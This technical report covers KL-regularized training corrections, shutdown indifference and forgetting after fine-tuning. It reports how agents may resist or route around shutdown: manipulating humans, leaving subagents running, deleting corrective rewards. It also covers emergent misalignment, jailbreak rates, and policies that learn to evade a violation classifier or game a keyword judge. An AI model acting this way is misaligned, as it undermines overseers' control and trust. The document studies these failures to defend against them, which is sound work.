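Suppose an agent hands a task back to the user in 20% of runs, fails in 40%, and succeeds in 40%. The reward is 1.95 (the natural logarithm of 7) for success and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, Z is 1 for runs in which the agent hands the task back and (1 + 7)/2 = 4 for runs in which it keeps the task. The correction subtracts log 4, or 1.39, from the reward of every run in which the agent keeps the task.

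| Policy | Hands back | Fails | Succeeds | Average reward | Divergence from π_ref in nats | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Trained on r | 5.9% | 11.8% | 82.4% | 1.60 | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| Trained on r − β log Z_b | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.36 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

Average reward falls by 0.24, but the lower divergence offsets about half of that, so the objective falls by 0.115. When the agent keeps the task, it succeeds 87.5% of the time under both trained policies, compared with 50% before training.

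Subtracting each block's average reward instead of β log Z_b would not hold the rate fixed. Under the reference policy, the average reward for keeping the task is 0.97, and subtracting it would leave the agent handing back 14% of tasks. This correction is too small because it ignores the gain from shifting toward successful runs. The average after training is 1.70, and subtracting that would give a rate of 26%, which is too large a correction because it ignores the divergence that the shift requires. β log Z_b equals the average reward after training minus β times the divergence within the block.

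A developer can also set a new rate, α_b, by adding a further β log(α_b/q_b) to the reward. If the developer raised the share of tasks handed back to 50%, the objective would be 0.75 lower than under π*. Changing the reference policy instead of the reward can produce the same policies. Adamczyk and colleagues show that a suitable change in the reward exactly offsets a change in the reference policy. In the example, the corrected reward has the same effect as training on the original reward from a reference policy that hands back half of its tasks. That training lowers the rate to 20%.

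Like the ordinary normalizer, Z_b doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so a developer can estimate it beforehand. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) comes close to the block correction. It groups texts that encode the same action into blocks. If every text in a block has the same reward and consequences, optimal training keeps the reference proportions within the block. In a single-step version of that case, β log Z_b equals the reward, so the correction would cancel the reward and return π_ref.

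*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts rewards at the level of outcomes. It divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, which makes outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. The block correction instead keeps the old proportions, whatever the rewards are.

The formula assumes that the model's choices alone decide which block a run falls into. If a user's reply or a random command result also affects the block, weighting whole runs treats luck as something the model controls, as in the earlier lottery example. The developer then has to find the multiplier by constrained reinforcement learning, which samples the real responses.

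### Compensating an agent for an event

The idea of offsetting what an agent gains or loses from an event comes from work on shutdown. An agent that earns reward only while it is running has an incentive to avoid shutdown. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which gives the agent extra reward when shutdown occurs so that it gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely.

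Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the general problem with a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. A person's appearance correctly shows whether they are old enough two-thirds of the time. The robot earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband. Humans check 1% of the time, and the robot loses 1 if a check finds a wrongly assigned wristband. The robot's best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per person on average, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

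They call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. Their remedy is a one-time corrective reward between the two stages:

C = V*(R) − V(R′, π)

R is the reward for assigning wristbands and R′ is the reward for serving drinks. V*(R) is the most the robot could still earn from R, and V(R′, π) is what its policy, π, will earn from R′. At the entrance, C cancels the reward the robot expects from drinks, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. By the time it serves drinks, C is in the past and no longer affects its choices, so it serves everyone who has a wristband.

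The term β log Z_b in the block correction plays a similar role to V(R′, π). If the first step of a run decides the block, and later steps involve no randomness except the agent's own, β log Z_b is exactly the value of continuing from there. The KL penalty also makes the event's reference rate optimal, because any departure from that rate increases the divergence without increasing the reward. Without the penalty, an indifferent agent could give the event any probability, since it gets the same reward whether or not the event occurs.

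Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe ways to change what the reward depends on. The reward for drinks could depend on whether a customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, because the robot's actual choices can't change that. Another method gives a constant reward whenever some event occurs. If the agent can't influence the event, it acts as though the event were impossible.

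### The argument for indifference and its objections

The argument that indifference keeps people in control has four premises:

1. An agent trained on reward will act to change an event's probability only if it expects more reward one way than the other.
2. A compensating reward can make the two expectations equal.
3. An agent with equal expectations will leave the event alone.
4. If the agent leaves the event alone, people can use the event to control it.

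The claim about incentives applies to a fully trained policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that at the KL-regularized optimum, every action the policy uses has the same value after subtracting β log(π/π_ref). It also gives an example of a suboptimal policy for which this fails. If the agent in the example of handing back tasks has not yet learned to succeed more often, keeping the task has an average corrected reward of 0.97 − 1.39, or about −0.41, and the best rate of handing back is 27% instead of 20%.

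Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation avoids this error by using the agent's own expected reward, but the developer has to update the compensation as the agent improves. The block correction could take the same approach by replacing β log Z_b with the current average reward in each block minus β times the current divergence within that block.

Making the expectations equal also requires accurate estimates. An error of δ in the correction changes the event's log-odds by δ/β. An error of 0.1 could raise a 20% rate to 22% when β = 1, and to 40% when β = 0.1.

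The correction is hardest to estimate when rare outputs earn high rewards. Suppose one in 1,000 outputs without the event exploits a flaw in the reward and earns 1, while all other outputs earn 0. With β = 0.1, Z is about 23 for the block without the event. A sample of 500 outputs from that block has a 61% chance of missing the exploit, in which case the estimate of Z is 1 and the correction is zero. Training that finds the exploit would then reduce the event's probability from 20% to 1.1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the developer must calculate the compensation with the agent's model of the world, even if that model is inaccurate, because the agent's incentives depend on what it expects.

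The compensation applies only to the event as the developer defines it. Suppose 95% of an agent's confirmation requests are clear and earn no reward, while the other 5% earn a reward of 3 and are so perfunctory that users approve them without reading. With β = 1, the block correction holds the total rate of requests fixed, but the perfunctory share rises from 5% to 51%. Shutdown is also hard to define. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and that switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents could be ineffective.

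Even with a good definition of the event and exact estimates, an agent may be able to bypass it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a game in which the agent's reward function has a 10% chance of a sign error. In half of the cases with an error, the human loses 50 units unless the agent shuts down. With a shutdown button that always works, the human has a strategy that gains 0.9 on average. Under compensation, an agent whose button is pressed receives the reward it would have expected from that point on.

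If avoiding the button is even slightly worse for the agent, it goes to the button and the human can still gain 0.9 on average. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, for example because the agent can reuse the button's parts, the agent avoids it and no human strategy has a positive average gain. A large fixed reward for shutdown doesn't help, because the agent then shuts down even when its reward function is correct.

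Carey also considers keeping the agent exactly indifferent at every point, including before it reaches the button, but the theory then often doesn't determine what the agent will do. Letting the human break every tie would make the agent defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

A KL penalty makes this less brittle. If β is 0.1 and avoiding an event brings an uncorrected benefit of 0.01, a 20% rate falls only to 18%. With β = 0.001, it falls to nearly zero. The block correction also compares whole runs, so Z_b already includes runs that avoid the button. The correction can still fail if the reference policy avoids the button so rarely that no such runs appear in the sample.

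Armstrong and O'Rourke identify another weakness, which is that an agent has no incentive to keep its corrective reward because it would neither gain nor lose anything by deleting it. They suggest reducing the amount C subtracts by a small fraction, which would give the agent a slight reason to preserve the correction.

An agent that doesn't try to influence whether it is told to shut down may still be hard to control, because its subagents may keep running. Carey and Everitt explain that under utility indifference, an agent plans its early actions as if no shutdown instruction will come. It therefore has no reason to make sure that its subagents will also stop, or to maintain equipment that only matters during shutdown. For example, a coding agent might start a background job that continues after the agent itself has stopped.

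Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, addresses this by scoring the agent on two imagined cases, one where the shutdown instruction arrives and one where it doesn't, whatever the agent does. The agent then has a reason to stay able to obey the instruction, but still no reason to influence whether it arrives.

### When indifference leads to obedience

A correction that preserves the reference policy's rates does not make the policy obedient. If the reference policy ignores 5% of shutdown instructions, the corrected policy will also ignore 5%.

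Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements. It shuts down whenever the human tells it to. It ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average. It is also cautious, meaning that shutting it down never leaves the human with negative expected utility. The last requirement stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that any such policy has non-negative expected utility for the human.

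Utility indifference produces a weaker version, in which the agent obeys every instruction that can actually arise under its policy, if the following conditions hold:

- Every early action that maximizes the agent's normal reward, assuming no shutdown instruction comes, leaves the human vigilant.
- After any such action, the agent can still obey, including by stopping its subagents.
- Under every policy, there is some chance that the human requests shutdown and some chance that they don't.
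- Under every policy, shutting down has non-negative expected utility for the human.

The penalty for ignoring an instruction must also be large enough. Causal indifference gives the full version under weaker conditions. It requires that at least one obedient policy exist and that, for every sufficiently large penalty, the optimal policy be cautious and keep the human vigilant.

Both results assume vigilance, which indifference doesn't guarantee. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a human prefers shutdown half the time and requests it whenever they prefer it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation happens to increase the agent's normal reward, so under either method the agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The human sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted, and their average utility is −1/4. The agent has no incentive to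 change the instruction, but it does so as a side effect. A constraint on the rate of shutdown requests would limit that side effect, although a manipulated human could still make the usual number of requests in the wrong cases.

Carey and Everitt themselves propose constrained optimization, which maximizes reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the solution is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. A developer who had that function could train the agent to maximize it directly and would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

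## Holding behavior fixed across prompts

The corrections so far apply to prompts that the developer trains on or can sample. But every prompt goes through the same network, so fine-tuning on one task can change behavior on others. A developer may want those other behaviors to stay the same, and may also want the model to treat a request the same way however the user words it.

### What the divergence on a task leaves out

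The usual KL penalty averages only over the task's prompts, so it does not measure spillover to other prompts, such as those about the held-out professions in the children's-story experiment.

Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before 90% of deletions. Its developer wants fewer questions in a disposable test environment, where mistakes do no harm, and trains the agent there until it asks only 20% of the time. Two training runs reach this target, but on users' own computers the agent still asks before 90% of deletions after run 1 and only 60% after run 2.

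| | Divergence in the test environment | Divergence on users' computers |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.36 nats | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1.36 nats | 0.31 nats |

A penalty on the task prompts can't distinguish the two runs, and it discourages the change the developer wants. A penalty on prompts from users' computers affects only run 2.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the divergence on an old task's prompts limits how far the average reward on that task can fall. They argue that divergence on the new task can substitute for divergence on the old task only when the two tasks are similar enough.

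### Forgetting and the divergence on the new task

Even so, the divergence on the new task may be a useful warning sign. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three language tasks (mathematics, science questions and tool use) and one robot task. For the language tasks, they trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings, then tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lost older abilities whenever it reached similar scores, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss.

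To find out why, they built an image classifier small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL(old||new), measured only on the digit images, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve explained 96% of the variation. KL(new||old) gave 0.93, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved gave between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, KL(old||new) gave an R² of 0.71.

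The digit task has many equally correct policies at different distances from the original model. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the five even digits is already correct on every even image. Training it to always answer "0" for those images keeps it correct but moves it by ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Supervised examples can cause this kind of unnecessary change because whoever writes them doesn't know how the model already answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues drew the labels from the correct distribution nearest to the original model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

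Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because the model trains on its own outputs. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, keeping only the correct outputs is an I-projection of the current policy, and refitting the network to them is an M-projection. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these two steps leads to the correct policy with the smallest KL(new||old) among those the model can represent. The proof requires the representable policies to form an exponential family, which a neural network's policies generally do not.

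Their experiments support the emphasis on the model's own outputs. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's correct answers retained old skills about as well as one that also penalized its wrong answers. A method that penalized wrong answers from another model forgot as much as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the outputs needn't come from the latest version of the model. Supervised fine-tuning on outputs the model regenerates once per pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially.

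Luo and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning naturally resists forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical images and financial charts. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the five tasks, measured just after it learned each task and again at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end |
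|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning still forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, so the table supports half of the claim in *RL's Razor*. But losses of 11 to 14 points are far from negligible. The KL penalty on the current task reduced the loss for this model, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent improvement in final accuracy across three model sizes.

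Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization, needs no data from earlier tasks. After each task it records which weights moved the most, then penalizes further movement in them during later tasks. The choice of weights matters, since protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. On prompts sampled from the earlier tasks, their method also kept divergence much lower than GSPO did.

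Part of the dispute comes from a misreading. Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as crediting the KL penalty in GRPO, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained without that penalty. They claim that the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, which doesn't necessarily mean that limiting the divergence prevents forgetting. The two may be correlated because both grow as training disturbs the network. A penalty can keep the divergence on the new task low while the network still changes in ways that show up only on other prompts.

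### Emergent misalignment and a penalty on the task's own prompts

Fine-tuning can make a model forget its good behavior. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to express racist views and suggest self-harm in reply to unrelated questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues looked for defenses that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Another model then judged its replies to general questions and to questions from the training domain. A good defense should prevent harmful replies to the general questions but let the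 model learn the training task, even an odd or undesirable one. Blocking all unusual behavior would also block legitimate customization.

They compared several defenses:

- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 compared the trained model with the original on the harmful training texts themselves.
- Persona steering added an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training, so that the weights had less reason to move that way, and removed it afterward.
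- Interleaving mixed in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples.
- Selected interleaving chose the harmless examples that deliberately misaligned models found much harder to predict than the aligned model did, and left out refusals.

Averaged over the four datasets, the results were as follows:

| Defense | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
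| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on task data | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed about 92% of the misalignment on general questions, even though it measured divergence only on the training data. It also cut what the model learned in the training domain by almost half. Selected interleaving protected slightly better against misalignment without reducing this learning. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

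An artificial arithmetic task showed the drawback of the penalty more clearly. Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 30–38% of these problems correctly. With the KL penalty, its score stayed between 0% and 1%, the same as before training, because the original model gave almost no probability to the right answers. But on questions in Faroese, a more realistic unfamiliar task, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

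These results may depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but largely because of response length. After the researchers normalized the lengths, the models again cycled between misalignment and realignment. Defenses that add examples therefore need a comparison with examples of similar length.

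### A penalty on separate alignment prompts

If the training data covers only one domain, little in training confines a harmful behavior to that domain. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow behavior alone, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient. Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to help much. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different schedules on one narrow dataset, and none of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

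The missing information can come from a second set of prompts, A, on which the developer wants no change:

loss on the task + β E_{x∼A}[ KL( π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x) ) ]

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* used a KL penalty to preserve behavior outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but did not respond in a misaligned way to general questions. However, according to Kaczér and colleagues, follow-up work found that misalignment spreads again after a small amount of training without the penalty.

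Mixing alignment examples into the training data works differently from a KL penalty. Each example gives one answer to its prompt, and training on it pulls the model toward that answer even if the model hasn't drifted. The KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the reference model's, and it is zero until the two differ. The difference between the methods largely disappears if the reference model writes the answers, because training on them then minimizes KL(π_ref||π), apart from sampling noise. Consistent with this, Kaczér and colleagues found that adding more examples from other sources made the model's replies less coherent, while adding more answers by the original model did not.

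The difference also appeared in tests on Qwen3-8B, which was trained on harmful medical advice with about 300 alignment examples as protection. Mixing in these examples prevented misalignment only when they were weighted heavily enough to hurt performance on the task. A KL penalty on the same examples balanced the two goals better and outperformed more elaborate methods, such as constraining the model's internal activations. No method avoided the trade-off entirely.

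The choice of prompts for A limits what the penalty can protect. In a related test, Gemma-2b-it was trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right, and it learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Alignment examples in which the assistant corrected mistakes about capital cities did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors, but examples about divisors did. A developer therefore has to guess where the damage will appear, although a penalty on unrelated prompts at least doesn't oppose the task.

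Kaczér and colleagues rank carefully chosen examples above a KL penalty. This appears to contradict the results with Qwen3-8B, but the two comparisons applied the penalty to different prompts. Kaczér's team measured it on the task data, where it conflicts directly with learning. A natural next test would be to combine their method of choosing examples with a KL penalty on the chosen prompts.

### A penalty on a few tokens

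A third approach keeps the task's prompts but restricts the penalty to certain tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe that refusals depend heavily on a small part of the vocabulary. They gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared its token probabilities with those of the same model before safety training. The 50 tokens with the largest average increase, which they call safety tokens, include "I", "cannot", "but" and "Such".

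Raising the scores of these tokens during generation cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised the success rate only to 41.5%. Raising the tokens' scores is therefore very effective at causing refusals, but the model can often refuse without them.

Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty on these 50 tokens at each position of the training answers. To get the target distribution, PACT multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by the token's importance and renormalizes over the set. The result is an exponential tilt of the reference, with the logarithm of the importance as the feature. Because PACT doesn't apply the same weights to the trained model's probabilities, even an unchanged model would generally incur a penalty. PACT therefore resists a decline in the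 most important safety tokens and also pushes the model to favor them more than it did originally.

The reference model's predictions can also be unreliable. If a training example contains a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, the reference model may itself predict a continuation of that answer. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the user's prompt and mixes the two predictions, mainly near the beginning of the answer.

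The next table shows what each component contributed when 500 of 5,000 examples in a news-classification dataset were harmful. Before fine-tuning on this dataset, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on StrongREJECT and 7.0% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised these rates to 83.7% and 95.0%.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
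| KL on the full vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL on safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| With importance weights | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With predictions made without the prompt | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With less of that correction later in the answer | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped, but changing the reference produced the largest improvement on HarmBench. PACT also worked on three other models fine-tuned on school mathematics. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, no HarmBench attacks succeeded after PACT training, compared with 87% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, PACT's list of tokens is specific to refusals, so it offers no obvious protection for a habit such as asking before deleting files.

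### Why the comparisons disagree

A KL penalty on the task data nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in experiments by Kaczér's team, but in the ablation of PACT it left most HarmBench attacks successful. Kaczér's team tested whether misbehavior spread to general questions far from the training data. In the PACT experiments, the training data itself contained harmful requests with compliant answers, so the task loss directly rewarded the behavior that the safety test measured.

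In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data with six objectives, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning and supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the task prompts. They measured narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism with a questionnaire. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased these traits after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while the model trained with the KL penalty showed no statistically significant change.

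The benefit didn't clearly extend to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Averaged over all amounts of training, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% without it on the mathematics data. On the other three datasets, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the penalty substantially slowed the growth of vulnerability to jailbreaks. The averages show no general advantage, though they could hide one late in training.

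Vennemeyer and colleagues also used a weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.001, a hundredth of the weight that Kaczér and colleagues used. At that weight, one nat of divergence adds only as much to the training objective as 0.001 nats of task loss. A developer can't assume that a result for "KL regularization" holds in another setting without checking the weight, the prompts and the text on which the penalty is measured.

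### One distribution for two wordings

Keeping old behavior on other prompts isn't enough if the old behavior was inconsistent. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when the user asks directly, but only 30% of the time when the user presents it as part of a story. Let q₁ and q₂ be the model's output distributions for the two prompts. The developer wants a single distribution, p, for both, with the smallest average divergence:

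½ KL(p||q₁) + ½ KL(p||q₂) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / √( q₁(y) q₂(y) ) )

The square root isn't a probability distribution yet, because its values generally add up to less than one. Dividing by their sum gives

g(y) = √( q₁(y) q₂(y) ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y √( q₁(y) q₂(y) )

and the average divergence becomes

KL(p||g) − log Z

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = g. The projection is therefore the normalized geometric mean of the two distributions, and the minimum value of the objective is −log Z. If the network can't represent g exactly, the two-step projection described earlier applies, with g as the intermediate target.

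The geometric mean of the two refusal rates is √(0.95 × 0.30), or 0.534, and that of the two non-refusal rates is √(0.05 × 0.70), or 0.187. Their sum, Z, is 0.721, so the new refusal rate is 0.534/0.721, or 74%, and the average divergence is −ln 0.721, or 0.33 nats. Equivalently, averaging the log-odds of the two refusal rates, 2.94 and −0.85, gives 1.05, which is the log-odds of 74%.

The projection makes the model consistent but weakens the safer behavior. The model complies with 26% of direct requests, up from 5%, because the constraint does not specify that refusal is the better answer. The table compares this result with two alternatives.

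| Method | Direct request refused | Story request refused | Average price in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 30% | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 74% | 74% | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic mean | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| Direct rate held fixed | 95% | 95% | 0.48 |

The arithmetic mean is the M-projection, which a developer would get by pooling equal numbers of answers to both prompts and training the model to imitate them. It weakens refusals even more than the geometric mean, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1. If the model refused 99.9% of direct requests, the geometric mean would give a refusal rate of 95%, but the arithmetic mean would give only 65%.

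These divergences apply when the developer equalizes only the refusal rate, so each prompt can keep its own style of refusal and compliance. Requiring identical output distributions is stricter. Suppose the harmful answers to the two prompts have the same wording, but the refusals differ enough to halve their contribution to Z. The refusal rate of the geometric mean then falls to 59%, and the average divergence rises to 0.79 nats. For most safety purposes, the developer should therefore constrain the behavior but not the exact text.

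### Anchoring on the more trustworthy wording

Holding the direct rate fixed requires 0.15 nats more divergence than using the geometric mean, but it improves the weaker behavior without weakening the stronger one. To do this, the developer must know which version of the prompt to trust. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) choose the version whose answers a program can check, such as a multiple-choice question about a harmful request, which has a definite right answer. Scoring a free-form reply requires a judge model, whose errors the policy may learn to exploit.

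Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) equalizes average rewards rather than output distributions. If the trusted version has average reward r₁ and the open-ended version has a lower average reward r₂, a symmetric penalty of (r₁ − r₂)² pushes r₁ down as strongly as it pushes r₂ up. Training can then close the gap by making the model worse at the trusted version. AIR uses the same square but treats r₁ as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty therefore acts only through the open-ended version, although the resulting changes to shared weights can still affect the trusted one.

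During training, AIR adds a term that multiplies each open-ended output's reward by r₁ − r₂. The term strengthens high-reward outputs when the open-ended version scores below the trusted one, and weakens them when it scores higher, on the assumption that the judge's scores are too high.

Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. They grouped different versions of the same problem and counted a group as correct only if the model handled every version correctly. In the table, "new" prompts come from different generating models and procedures than the training prompts. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, handled 85% of the new safety prompts correctly but only 26% of the groups.

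| Groups entirely correct | GRPO | With symmetric penalty | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new prompts | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral reasoning, new prompts | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, new prompts | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

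The symmetric penalty was meant to improve consistency but reduced it on safety and moral reasoning. The harm was small in mathematics, where programs can check most versions and the rewards are about equally reliable. This pattern fits the explanation that the penalty lowers performance on the trusted version, but the table doesn't report that version separately. AIR's gains also didn't hold in every setting. When GSPO replaced GRPO, AIR lowered the score on new mathematics groups from 54.9% to 51.3%.

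In another test, the reward for open-ended safety prompts depended only on whether the reply contained words such as "I am sorry". With GRPO alone, the model soon earned nearly the maximum reward, but its replies were not safe according to a stronger judge. With AIR, the model also learned to use the rewarded words, and its replies became safe by the same judge's standard.

Equal average reward doesn't guarantee equal behavior. A model could choose the right option in a multiple-choice test 90% of the time and get the same average score on free-form replies by refusing everything, including harmless parts of the request. AIR also depends on the trusted version being at least as good a measure of the desired behavior as the free-form version. If a model reasons well in free-form replies but often gets multiple-choice questions wrong, AIR pushes the free-form replies down toward the lower multiple-choice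 score.

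## What a small divergence guarantees

Choosing which wording of a request to trust means judging which behavior is better. The methods in this report rest on a broader judgment that the best policy satisfying a constraint is the one nearest the starting policy. This assumes that the starting policy is good, that KL divergence measures damage to it, and that the constraint captures the behavior the developer wants. If all three assumptions hold, the projection corrects the behavior with the least possible harm.

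Papers often take for granted that a small divergence means little damage to the model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) studies models whose outputs others may use for training. It limits a released model's KL divergence from a reference model to preserve output quality, and describes this use of KL as customary in alignment research.

### How far a behavior can move

KL divergence doesn't measure harm, so a harmless change and a disastrous one can have the same divergence. If a model used to end half its messages with a certain phrase and now ends all of them with it, the divergence is 0.69 nats. The divergence is also 0.69 nats if the probability that the model wipes the user's disk rises from one in a million to 6.8%.

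A limit on the divergence does restrict such changes, through the data-processing inequality. This states that the divergence between two distributions can't increase when we look at only one feature of the outputs. If a behavior has probability a under the reference policy and b under the new one, then

b ln( b/a ) + (1−b) ln( (1−b)/(1−a) ) ≤ KL(π||π_ref)

The proof uses the earlier split of the divergence into a part between blocks and a part within them. The part within blocks can't be negative, and block rescaling makes it zero, so a policy can reach the limit exactly. The table shows the highest rate each budget allows.

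| Rate under the reference policy | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 36% |

For the top right entry, the behavior becomes 95,000 times as likely, and the divergence is 0.095 ln(95,000) + 0.905 ln(0.905) ≈ 1.09 − 0.09 = 1 nat. The possible relative change is smaller for common behaviors, but a model that asks for confirmation 90% of the time could still end up asking only 85.5%, 74% or 31% of the time under the three budgets.

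These budgets apply to whole outputs, so a divergence of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 200 tokens. If the budget is an average over prompts, a kind of request that makes up 1% of the total could diverge by up to 100 times the budget while the average stays within it.

### When a classifier misses violations

A projection enforces only what the developer measures. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write more factual summaries. Their checker accepted a summary if it contained at least four named entities, such as people or places, and all of them appeared in the source. A summary of a match could pass even if it named the right teams but reported the wrong winner.

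Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of runs, and a classifier catches 90% of violations with no false alarms. Projecting the reference policy onto the set of policies that never produce a flagged run removes the 9% of runs that are flagged and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.91. The true violation rate falls from 10% to 1.1%, although violations the classifier misses rise slightly, from 1% to 1.1% of runs.

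The result is much worse if the reward favors violations. Suppose breaking the rule raises a run's reward r enough to multiply its weight, exp(r/β), by 10.

| Policy | Complies | Violates and is caught | Violates and is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Trained on the reward | 47.4% | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| After the projection | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The classifier now flags no violations, but the agent breaks the rule as often as it did before training. The projection removes the flagged runs but doesn't change the ratio of missed violations to compliant runs that the reward produced. If the reward multiplied the weight of violating runs by 100, the corrected policy would break the rule 53% of the time.

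Testing the classifier on the reference policy's outputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier catches 90% of violations in those outputs but none of the violations that remain after the projection. The developer needs people to check a sample of the corrected policy's outputs, including ones the classifier accepted.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

The projection identity also limits how far the average of a score can rise. Putting any score s in place of the reward, and dropping a divergence term that can't be negative, gives for every β > 0

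E_π[s] ≤ β KL(π||π_ref) + β log E_ref[ exp(s/β) ]

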